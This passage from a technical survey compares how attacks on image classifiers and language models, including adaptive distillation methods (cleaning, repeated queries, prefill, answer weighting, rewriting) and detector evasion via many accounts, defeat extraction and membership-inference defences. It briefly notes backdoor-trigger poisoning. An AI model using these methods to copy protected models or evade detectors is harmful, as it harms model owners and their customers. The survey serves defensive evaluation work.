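D-DAE, an attack published by Chen, Guan and colleagues in 2023, tries to recover the original scores from those altered by a defence. The attacker trains small shadow models, applies known defences to their outputs and trains a network to reverse the changes. A separate classifier identifies which defence the service is using. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two parts. It reports improvements in the copy's accuracy of up to 82.42% against four defences, and promising results on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

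Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, re-tested several defences with D-DAE and their own attack, partial Bayes. In the ideal form of partial Bayes, the attacker lists every possible set of true scores, works out what the defence would return for each, and averages the sets whose output matches the answer received. If the defence returns (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) only when the true scores are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the attacker recovers them exactly. If it also returns that answer for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the estimate is the average of the two sets, (0.6, 0.25, 0.15).

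The table shows the accuracy of copies of a Caltech256 classifier, which sorts images into 256 object classes. Each attack queried the classifier with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, as in Knockoff Nets. ModelGuard-S is Tang and colleagues' own defence.

| Defence | Scores as returned | Top label only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.2% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
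| Prediction Poisoning | 66.2% | 72.5% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 75.2% |

Prediction Poisoning appears to lower the copied model's accuracy by 17 points, but D-DAE recovers 14 of those points. An attacker who uses only the top label recovers six.

The results for partial Bayes need more caution. Tang and colleagues could not list every possible set of scores for 256 classes, so they searched only near the true scores, which a real attacker would not know. Their result approximates what an attacker with unlimited computing power could achieve. This matters most for Adaptive Misinformation, because D-DAE gained only about one point against it on Caltech256 and did worse than using the unrepaired scores on the three other datasets. The better evidence against Adaptive Misinformation is its result against Black-Box Dissector and the likelihood that some attackers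 have ordinary-looking images.

*BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that customers use in their own models. Services can protect an encoder by rounding these numbers, adding noise or keeping only the largest. BESA trains 128 shadow encoders to learn what each defence does and how to reverse it.

Ren and colleagues added BESA to three existing attacks. On handwritten digits, against a defence combining rounding and noise, it raised one copied encoder's accuracy from 71.24% to 95.87%. On CIFAR-10, against noise alone, it raised another copy's accuracy from 62.33% to 78.59%. Training the recovery network for CIFAR-10 took about six hours, and an attacker can reuse it against other encoders.

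BESA also helped against defences it had not been trained on, though often by less. When the service kept only the largest numbers, BESA raised one attack's score on digits by 17.6 points if it had been trained on that defence and by 7.0 points if it had not. The comparison is rough, because the attack without BESA scored 79.65% in one test and 57.43% in the other. The main results leave out undefended encoders, so they do not show how much of each defence's effect remained after BESA.

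### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard-S for an attacker who knows the defence and the target's architecture and can make unlimited queries. It gives the same answer for many different sets of true scores. For each class, the service keeps a list of score vectors that it has already returned. It answers a query with the first vector on the list that is close enough to the new prediction. If none is close enough, it returns the new prediction and adds it to the end of the list.

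"Close enough" means the absolute differences between the scores add up to no more than a limit ε. In the example above, they add up to 0.6, and the tests set ε to 1.0. Because the order of the list is fixed, repeating a query always produces the same answer. If the service picked the closest vector instead, the answer could change as the list grew, and the attacker could learn from the change.

Tang and colleagues prove that no recovery method can have an expected squared error below

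(*NC*/2πe) × e^(2*h*/*NC*),

where *N* is the number of queries, *C* the number of classes and *h* the uncertainty about the true scores that remains after seeing the returned ones (their conditional entropy). The proof limits how well an attacker can recover the scores. It does not limit how accurate a copy they can train, since the top label alone may be enough.

For the tests, Tang and colleagues combined two sources of queries, Knockoff Nets and the improved version of Papernot and colleagues' attack, with up to seven ways of using the answers. One of these ways, from Jagielski and colleagues, also trains the substitute to recognise how an image has been rotated, which requires no extra queries. The table shows the most accurate copy that any of these attacks produced.

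| Dataset | No defence | Service returns only labels | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 71.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

ModelGuard-S protects about as well as withholding the scores altogether, but customers still receive scores they can use, for example to detect images unlike anything the model was trained on. With only ten classes, neither defence achieves much, because an attacker can make a good copy from the labels alone.

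Three of the figures for ModelGuard-S are slightly too low. The defence never changes the top label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use any attack that works against a service that returns only labels. The best such attack in the test averages the labels for several altered versions of each image. It would produce the same copy of the model against ModelGuard-S as against a label-only service, with an accuracy of 75.8% on Caltech256, 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and 86.2% on CIFAR-10.

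Even these figures are lower bounds, because Tang and colleagues did not test Black-Box Dissector, which was designed to extract more from labels, or an attacker with images from the same source as the training data. Both could do better than the attacks tested without recovering any scores.

### Newer attacks and defences

Designers have begun to take adaptive attackers more seriously. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there had been "little discussion" of how defences that alter scores perform against them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who knows their defence, QUEEN, and tested it against both D-DAE and partial Bayes. QUEEN estimates how much a customer's queries have revealed about each class. Once the total passes a threshold, it returns scores meant to reverse the substitute's training, much as in the worked example.

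QUEEN's threat model still limits the attacker to complete confidence scores and two common loss functions. An attacker who knows the defence has no reason to accept either limit. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which proposes a way to mark a model so its owner can recognise copies, likewise describes recovering clean answers as a standard way for attackers to get around altered scores. These examples suggest that adaptive tests are becoming more common, but they are too few to show that such tests are now usual. There seems to be no count of adaptive tests like the one for defences against adversarial examples.

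Much of the work on newer attacks aims to improve the generator. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) traces this work from MAZE to DFMS-DG, which uses a diffusion-based generator to produce more varied images and makes better copies even of targets trained to resist adversarial examples. MetaDFME, the attack in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, changes how the generator learns, because earlier attacks updated it at each step without considering the images from other steps. These attacks matter most when the attacker has no suitable data. Tests with real photographs are still needed, because photographs usually produce better copies when the attacker can get them.

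*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of two extraction attacks throughout its experiments. Knockoff Nets remains a reasonable baseline for an attacker with public photographs and access to scores. If a defence alters those scores, however, the tests above show that the same photographs can give very different results depending on whether the attacker trains on the altered scores, repairs them or keeps only the labels.

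## Distillation of language models: budgets, interfaces and later training

Someone copying an image classifier gets at most a list of scores for each query. A language model's answer contains far more information, especially if the model writes out its reasoning first. An attacker can collect these reasoning traces and train a smaller model, called the student in work on distillation, to reproduce them.

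Distillation was already controversial in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was accused of training on the outputs of American companies' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese competitors, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory that named these companies and three others. MeriTalk reported the agencies' estimate that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

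Anthropic also said it was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. Researchers have proposed several such defences and in 2026 began testing them against stronger attackers.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the defence that later researchers have re-tested most. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes those probabilities so that a student model trained on the text learns less or gets worse. The owner does not know which model the attacker will train, so ADS uses a small open model, the proxy, in its place.

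1. The owner measures the proxy's loss on a task worth protecting, such as maths problems, and finds the direction *g* in which a change to the proxy's parameters would raise that loss fastest.
2. The owner saves a second copy of the proxy and shifts its parameters by ε*g*, where ε is tiny. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. Before the target chooses each token, both copies calculate a probability for every possible token. Each token then gets the score

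(1/τ) × log *p*_target + λ × (log *p*_worse − log *p*_proxy)/ε,

and the target picks it with a probability proportional to e^score. Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, and λ is the strength of the defence.

The defence favours tokens to which a worse copy of the proxy assigns a higher probability than the original proxy does. Training on those tokens pushes the proxy towards the worse copy, and Savani and colleagues expected it to degrade other students in the same way.

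ADS has most effect where the target is undecided between tokens. Suppose the target is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the temperature is 1, and the second part of the score is −0.5 for the first token and +0.5 for the second. The probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64, so the target will now usually write the second token, which is the harmful one. If the original probabilities had been 0.95 and 0.05, the same scores would have changed them only to 0.87 and 0.13.

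In the original test, the proxy and the student came from different model families. ADS could leave the student worse at the task than before training while the target still answered 70% of problems correctly. Raising the temperature instead had the same effect only after the target's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

Even a drop to 70% accuracy would be a serious loss for honest customers. Without the defence, the target solves about 90% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions, so customers would receive about three times as many wrong answers. ADS also makes the text worse by inserting irrelevant words, and sometimes the target repeats nonsense until it reaches the maximum length.

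### Query budget, data budget and interface

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that the attacker in the original test sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. They propose describing the attacker as (*Q*, *D*, *P*). The query budget *Q* is the total number of queries, and the data budget *D* is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile *P* covers what customers can send, how the service processes the answer, and what it returns. For example, it records whether customers can set the temperature, whether the service shortens long answers, and whether it reveals token probabilities.

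Most work on extraction uses a single query budget. Libon and colleagues separate the total number of queries, *Q*, from the number of distinct prompts, *D*, because writing good new prompts is expensive, while repeating an old one costs only as much as a query. They do not count anything the attacker does on their own computers towards either budget, since the model's owner cannot limit it. A limit on each account does not necessarily limit *Q* either, because an attacker can use many accounts. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

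Libon and colleagues then re-tested ADS with the original models and the same share of GSM8K, which gave the attacker 5,231 prompts. They focused on five ADS strength settings that left the target at least 70% accurate.

The first attacker tested could make only 5,231 queries, as in the original test. Deleting repeated characters, lines and phrases from the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. In the original test, the student was worse than an untrained one at the stronger settings, but after this cleaning it did better than an untrained one at all five settings. The attacker needed no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence.

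Other ways of processing the text gave very different results. When another language model marked nonsensical tokens for deletion, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the target did. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly, and removing tokens that the student found improbable made the simple cleaning less effective. A tester who had tried only the last two methods might have concluded that processing the text was no threat to ADS.

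Libon and colleagues then raised the query budget, *Q*, to as much as four times the number of prompts, *D*. The attacker repeated a prompt up to twice if the answer was wrong. At the three mildest settings, a budget of at least 2*D* (10,462 queries) brought the student almost back to the accuracy it would have reached without ADS. The same defence could appear to reduce the student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few per cent, depending on *Q* alone.

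Finally, they tested prefill, an interface feature on some services that lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Supplying one ordinary opening word raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. With larger budgets, the student recovered almost completely at all five settings. A fixed opening makes the target's predictions of what comes next more certain, which leaves ADS less room to change the target's choices. Services differ on this feature, and Anthropic has removed it from its newer models, so an owner needs a test that matches the service they run.

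### How many queries to allow

Any fixed value of *Q* is somewhat arbitrary. Libon and colleagues suggest deriving it from how the defence affects honest customers, and call the result the matched-utility budget. If ADS makes the target less accurate, customers who need correct answers will have to ask again. An attacker should get at least as many attempts per prompt as these customers need.

In a simplified case where each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, a customer needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, queries per prompt. For 5,231 prompts, *Q* is about 7,470. If a stronger defence lowered the success rate to 50%, *Q* would rise to 10,462. An owner who damages the answers more must therefore also assume that the attacker will send more queries.

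Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises the budget further. Suppose the target solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its average success rate is still 70%, but customers need about 1.56 queries per prompt, and *Q* is about 8,140. Libon and colleagues estimated the number of attempts from actual answers, counting only problems that the target solved within 16 tries. This covered over 90% of the problems but left out the hardest, so the true budget is larger than their estimate.

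With the matched-utility budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger of the five settings. Libon and colleagues interpolated this result from the budgets they tested rather than measuring it directly. They also checked an undefended target, where the extra attempts made almost no difference, so the recovery came from undoing ADS and not simply from having more data.

Both the customer and the attacker in this calculation must be able to recognise a wrong answer. That is easy with GSM8K, which includes the solutions. An attacker with new maths problems might have to submit each one several times and trust the most common answer, which would use more of the budget. The three parts of the framework do not cover whether the attacker can check answers, so a tester should state this as well.

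### The distillation game

An attacker can also learn more from the same answers without sending any further queries. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe distillation as a contest between an owner, who decides how to alter the target's answers, and an attacker, who decides how much weight to give each answer in training. If *v*(*x*, *y*) is the value to the student of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the outcome of the game is

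min over defences [ max over weightings [ average of *v*(*x*, *y*) ] ].

Two limits keep the game realistic. The altered answers must stay close to the target's normal ones, so customers still get a useful service. The attacker's weighting must stay close to the answers received, because the attacker can emphasise some of them but cannot invent new ones. If the second limit is zero, the attacker weights all answers equally, as in the original test of ADS. Allouah and colleagues call this attacker a passive student.

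For any fixed defence, they prove that the attacker's best choice is to weight each answer in proportion to e^(η*v*), where *v* is the answer's value for training the student and η controls how selective the attacker is. They estimate *v* by checking whether training on the answer would lower the student's loss on a separate set of problems. Suppose a training batch consists of a clear solution with a value of 2 and a nonsensical one with a value of 0. With η = 0.5, the clear solution gets 73% of the weight and the nonsensical one gets 27%, instead of 50% each.

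The same mathematics shows that the owner's best response to a fixed student is to make valuable answers less likely. ADS approximates this rule. Allouah and colleagues also derived a defence that needs less compute, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which raises the token probabilities of the target and a small proxy each to a chosen power, then multiplies them. This makes the target less likely to write text to which the proxy assigns low probability.

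The tests of both defences used GSM8K and MATH, a harder problem set. The adaptive student in the table uses the weighting above, and both students train on the same answers.

| Problems | Defence | Target accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
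| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Against ADS, the adaptive student's accuracy was about 50% higher than the passive one's in relative terms on both sets of problems, a gain of about 17 percentage points on GSM8K and between four and five on MATH. The weighting made no real difference without a defence, so it seems to work by avoiding the damaged text. On GSM8K, ADS lowered accuracy by about five points for both the adaptive student and honest customers. It also made the customers wait almost three times as long.

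The ranking of the defences also changed on GSM8K, where ADS looked better than PoE against the passive student but slightly worse against the adaptive one. With only three runs of each experiment, the two-point difference could easily be chance. On MATH, even PoE's apparent weakness against the adaptive student is uncertain, because the results varied so much between runs.

These results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Allouah and colleagues did not let the attacker repeat prompts or clean the text, and Libon and colleagues did not use weighting. Combining the methods might recover more. The proof does not rule this out, because it shows only that the weighting is optimal for a given estimate of value, not that it produces the most accurate student.

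Simple filtering helped much less than weighting. Discarding every trace with unexpected characters or long repetitions raised the passive student's accuracy against ADS by 2.6 points. The adaptive student, trained on unfiltered traces, scored almost 16 points higher than this filtered passive student. Libon and colleagues may have gained more from cleaning because they removed the repetitions but kept the useful reasoning around them.

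Allouah and colleagues also show why a tester should read the defended answers. A defence by Ma and colleagues rewrites traces after the target has produced them. They reported that it cut a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% while slightly improving the target's. In the rewritten data they published, however, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. Such a defence may stop distillation, but it would leave customers almost no reasoning to check.

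Testers also cannot compare defences by their strength settings. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy in ADS with a smaller model from the same family, the target's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 21% at the same strength setting, λ. They had to roughly halve λ to restore it. A fair comparison therefore requires adjusting each defence until the target is about equally accurate under all of them, as in the table.

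### Training after distillation

Developers of reasoning models often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should include this step. Libon and colleagues' framework already allows it, because it doesn't limit the attacker's own computation, but they measured the student immediately after distillation.

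The argument is plausible. In one of Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 19.8% on three sets of maths problems after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5% after both. An attacker who wants the best possible model would therefore do both. In its report, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which also suggests that real attackers use this method.

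To test ADS, Javaheri and colleagues distilled a small Qwen model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with the Llama model and a different target. The low, mild and high settings reduced the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The table shows average accuracy on the three sets of problems.

| Student's training data | Qwen, before | Qwen, after reinforcement learning | Llama, before | Llama, after reinforcement learning |
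|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, low | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, mild | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, high | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

After further training, the Qwen student no longer showed any damage from low or mild ADS. A tester who stopped after distillation would have credited the mild setting with a reduction of more than seven points, although the final model was no worse. The high setting did lasting damage, but it also made the target almost useless, so no owner could adopt it.

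But distillation had barely helped this attacker. Reinforcement learning alone took the Qwen model to an average of 40.3%, and adding undefended distillation raised that only to 40.6%, so even a perfect defence could not have changed the average much. The evidence is somewhat better on Minerva, one of the harder sets, where undefended distillation added 2.5 points and the student facing mild ADS kept 2.3 of them.

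The Llama results suggest the opposite. Undefended distillation raised the score after reinforcement learning by 3.6 points, and both ADS settings eliminated that gain. The defended students finished two to three points below the model that had skipped distillation. That comparison is rough because the result given for the undistilled Llama model is identical to one from another experiment in the paper, which used easier training questions. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defended students may simply have learned from a worse model. That would still protect the owner, but customers would also get worse answers.

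The paper's tests of ADS therefore don't fully support its title. Reinforcement learning reversed the result for one student but not the other, and both were far smaller than the models a rival company would train. The experiments do show that a tester needs to compare distillation with reinforcement learning alone, because the value of distillation to an attacker is its improvement over that baseline. A defence works to the extent that it removes this improvement.

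Javaheri and colleagues also report that the methods some commercial services use to hide their models' full reasoning gave little protection once the student had gone through reinforcement learning.

### A defence tested by its designers

Some designers still assume a simple attacker. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) describes one who collects traces and trains on them in the standard way. By contrast, in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to undo their own defence and reported that one attempt largely succeeded.

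The defence changes the style of the target model's answers and is meant to keep the final answer correct. It adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while the model writes, which pushes it towards one of four styles. The model may reason in informal notes, begin with an irrelevant problem, follow a wrong approach before correcting itself, or use dense jargon. The service applies the defence only to customers whom a separate detector has flagged as attackers, and switches between the styles at random.

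The defence runs much faster than ADS. On 20 GSM8K problems, the undefended target took 200 seconds, the restyled one 236 and ADS 719. The defence lowered the GSM8K accuracy of a student trained directly on the altered answers by between 9% and just over 11% for three of the four models tested, and by less for the strongest.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay then tested two ways of cleaning the answers. An older paraphrasing program, which replaces words and reorders sentences, did not help the student, and its output still contained the digressions and false starts. But when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a more capable language model, rewrote the answers in a plain style and removed irrelevant passages, students could learn from them easily again. The rewriting instructions did not mention the four styles, so the attacker did not need to know how the defence worked.

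Rewriting also changed which styles looked most protective. Before rewriting, answers that started with an irrelevant problem were the most damaging on GSM8K, lowering one student's accuracy by up to 32%. After rewriting, they were among the easiest for students to learn from, because these long answers still contained detailed solutions. The informal notes were shorter and gave the rewriter less material. An owner who chose a style using only the simple test could pick one that is particularly easy to repair.

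Rewriting makes the results harder to interpret, because the rewriting model has 14 billion parameters and the target has 12 billion, so the student may have learned partly from the rewriter's own ability. Ngo and Chattopadhyay told the rewriter to preserve every fact and calculation, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Training another student on solutions that the rewriter produced without seeing the target's answers would be a useful check. Libon and colleagues largely avoided the problem by allowing their outside model only to delete words.

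Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that their defence is only partly robust against a capable attacker, and present it as a way to raise the attacker's costs. Whether raising costs counts as success depends on the threat model. If the attacker's computation is free, as Libon and colleagues assume, the rewriting attack largely defeats the defence. If the attacker has a limited budget, the defence might still deter some attacks, but its designers would have to compare the cost of rewriting with the cost of getting equally good training data elsewhere.

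The defence also depends on the detector. Ngo and Chattopadhyay simulated a detector that misses some queries by restyling only part of the student's training data. When they restyled half of the answers or fewer, students did about as well as with no defence. The damage became pronounced only at 75%. Detectors may struggle to catch that many queries, since Anthropic reports that attackers spread their queries over many accounts and mix them with unrelated customers' requests. A full test would also have to measure how often the detector wrongly flags honest customers, who would then get the digressions and false starts meant for attackers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay left this to future work.

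## Assembling a suite and comparing attacks on equal terms

A suite needs a strong attack at every level of access that the defence is claimed to resist, because leaving one out can change the verdict on the defence. If a company promises protection against anyone who can query its model, testers need attacks that use the confidence scores and attacks that use only the predicted class, since a customer who receives scores can ignore them. Testers need white-box attacks only if the company also promises protection against people who can read the parameters.

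The attacks should also work on different principles, because the best attack on one model may do badly on another. Chen and colleagues, whose full-pipeline framework is the source of the "audit" and "attack" modes, tested membership attacks while changing one part of the training at a time. The table shows the attacks' accuracy in audit mode against two CIFAR-100 classifiers, one trained from scratch and one fine-tuned from an ImageNet model.

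| Attack | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold for each class | 82.2% | 58.2% |
| Predicted threshold for each record (Bertran and colleagues) | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| LiRA | 74.5% | 59.9% |
| RMIA | 72.8% | 65.9% |

A tester who kept only the attack with the highest accuracy in the first column would conclude that fine-tuning cuts attack accuracy from 82% to 58%. With all four attacks, the highest accuracy falls only to 73%.

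The best attack also depends on the metric. Against a smaller classifier, Bertran and colleagues' attack was more accurate than RMIA (80.5% versus 75.3%), but at an FPR of 0.1% it found 0.24% of members and RMIA found 9.4%. The choice of attack can also change how defences rank. Chen and colleagues compared two methods of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model. Which method came closer to a model retrained without those records depended on the membership attack they used.

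At least one attack should be adaptive, and every attack should also be run on the same model without the defence, as a control. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for running many attacks and defences through one interface, tests LiRA on a deliberately overfitted face classifier. At an FPR of 1%, the online form found 2.7% of members, but the offline form found only 0.83%, which is no better than guessing. A tester who ran only the offline form on a defended version would also have seen a near-chance result and, without the control, might have credited the defence.

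### Matched models, data and budgets

A comparison of attacks should use the same target, the same starting point for the substitute, the same data and the same budget, so that any difference in the results comes from the methods. A comparison of defences should keep the attack fixed and change only the defence.

Giving every attack the same budget can still favour one of them. Chen and colleagues trained five shadow models for the attacks that need them. Five are too few for LiRA, which probably explains much of its low ranking in the table. The ranking is useful to someone who can train only five models, but it is not evidence that an auditor should prefer a simple confidence threshold. Researchers comparing attacks should try several budgets, and a test of a defence should give each attack the largest budget the threat model allows.

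A defence that works against a weak attack can also fail against a stronger version of it. Waheed and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a language model's training data, then trained the model with DP-SGD at ε = 1. DP-SGD cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0% when they altered 67 records, but the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time when they altered 3,367. This attack is neither model extraction nor membership inference, but testing a defence against either of those at a single attack strength could mislead in the same way.

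### Six extraction attacks under the same conditions

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on language models, ten defences, and two adaptive attacks that rewrite the target's answers before training on them. In the comparison of attacks, the target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Every substitute started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and each attacker could send 1,000 queries.

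The simplest attack, SeqKD, trains the substitute directly on the target's answers. SODA starts with the SeqKD copy and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own. GAD trains the substitute against a second model whose task is to distinguish the substitute's answers from the target's. LoRD repeatedly compares the substitute's attempts with the target's answers. Model Leeching puts questions into templates and keeps only the extracted answer text. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the other 997 from templates and the target's replies.

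The accuracy figures below are averages over six tasks, including GSM8K maths questions. Fidelity here measures how similar in meaning the copy's answers are to the target's, with 1 for identical text and about 0 for unrelated text. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

| Attack | Average accuracy | GSM8K | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
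| SODA | 61.1% | 85.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 84.8% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 84.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 84.5% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.8% | 86.1% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

GAD had the lowest average but the highest score on GSM8K. Much of its deficit came from a test of general knowledge, where it scored 35.1% compared with SeqKD's 58.6%. Model Leeching nearly matched the leaders in accuracy but had the lowest fidelity, probably because a substitute trained on bare answers learns little about how the target writes. Choosing a suite by average accuracy alone would therefore leave out the best attack on maths and the best at imitating the target.

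The table omits the substitute's scores before the attack, so it does not show how much any of these attacks stole. SeqKD's average accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. Because a hundredfold increase in queries barely changed the accuracy, the substitute probably had most of it before the attack. The ranking may partly reflect which methods did the least damage to an already capable model.

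The benchmark also did not match how intensively the attacks trained. SeqKD and QEDKS both train directly on the target's answers, but QEDKS used a learning rate ten times as high and made four times as many updates. A difference in their results could therefore come from the questions or from the training.

### Ten defences against fewer attacks

To test the defences, Liu, Zhao and colleagues switched to a pair of Qwen models and used at most three of the six attacks. Three of the defences are meant to make the answers less useful for training. The table shows the average accuracy of the copies.

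| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

ADS lowered the QEDKS copy's score by 3.5 points and barely affected the SeqKD and SODA copies. Liu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacks use the altered answers differently. But SeqKD and SODA may have copied too little for any defence to matter. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the substitute model chose the same option as the target 27.8% of the time before extraction, compared with 25.2% after SeqKD, 25.4% after SODA and 46.7% after QEDKS. By this measure, only QEDKS had extracted anything, so it was the only one of the three attacks that could properly test ADS.

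Another group of defences hides a statistical signal in the answers so that the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. Here the undefended control showed that a detection was a false alarm. The detector gave a *p*-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which looks like proof of copying, for a QEDKS copy trained on answers marked by a method called Radioactivity, but it gave almost the same value, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, for a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers.

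The adaptive attacks tried to remove such signals by running the answers through a paraphrasing program or translating them into French and back. With SeqKD, the *p*-value for Radioactivity rose from 0.31 to 0.53 after paraphrasing and to 0.80 after translation. Rewriting therefore weakened the signal, but 0.31 was already too high to be convincing evidence of copying. Rewriting also reduced the copy's fidelity from 0.38 to 0.17 after paraphrasing and to 0.09 after translation. Translation cut its accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%. A more capable rewriter might do less harm, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay found when they used a modern language model to clean up altered answers.

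Three other defences look for suspicious queries. Two of them, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS queries but at most 5% of the SeqKD batches, which came from a pool of mostly real user requests. Neither flagged an honest batch, but the test included only four. A detector that flagged half of all honest batches would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time.

### Nine settings against one simple attacker

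In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied the defence. The target answered 10,000 prompts once, and Jiang applied nine defence settings to those same answers. Three paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom, three replaced between 5% and 30% of them with wrong ones, two limited their length, and one removed the reasoning. The attacker trained the same student model on each version without filtering.

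Removing the reasoning was the only setting that clearly hurt the copy. It cut the copy's accuracy on competition maths problems from 67.8% to 31.4%, but it also cut the target's own accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6%, so customers lost more than the attacker. Under the other eight settings, the copy scored between 63.4% and 69.4%. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so these differences could easily be chance.

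Jiang notes that the copy trained without reasoning was worse at maths than the student had been before the attack. An attacker would throw that copy away and keep the original student, so the defence can have deprived the attacker of at most the usual gain from distillation. The main results do not show how large that gain was. The paraphrasing test has a different weakness, because the service paraphrased its answers with the same model that the attacker used as a student, which may have made them unusually easy for that student to learn from.

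### When one protection weakens the other

A company that claims its model resists both extraction and membership inference has to test both attacks on that same model, because a change that helps against one can make the other easier. Liu, Wen and colleagues ran both attacks on 20 image classifiers in *ML-Doctor* (2021). Extraction tended to be less successful on classifiers where membership inference was more successful, with a correlation of −0.82. *Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2022) also reports a negative correlation.

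Liu, Wen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A model that has memorised its training data reveals whose data it was trained on, but its behaviour is harder to learn from other data. Much of the correlation reflects differences between datasets, so it does not show on its own that a defence would trade one risk for the other. Better evidence comes from training the same models for longer, which made membership inference more successful and extraction less successful between 10 and 100 passes through the data. An owner who stops training early to protect the people in the data may therefore make the model easier to copy.

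They also tested two defences against both attacks. DP-SGD generally reduced membership inference, and so did releasing a student model in place of the original, though by less. Neither defence was effective against extraction.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) collected evidence on many more combinations in a review of unintended interactions between defences and risks. The table gives their conclusions for five measures that a model's owner might adopt.

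| Measure | Membership inference | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Harder | Listed as unexplored |
| Training on adversarial examples | Easier | Easier |
| Removing outliers and retraining | Easier for some remaining records | Listed as unexplored |
| Watermarking the model | Easier (conjecture) | Owner can detect copies |
| Explaining each prediction | Easier | Easier |

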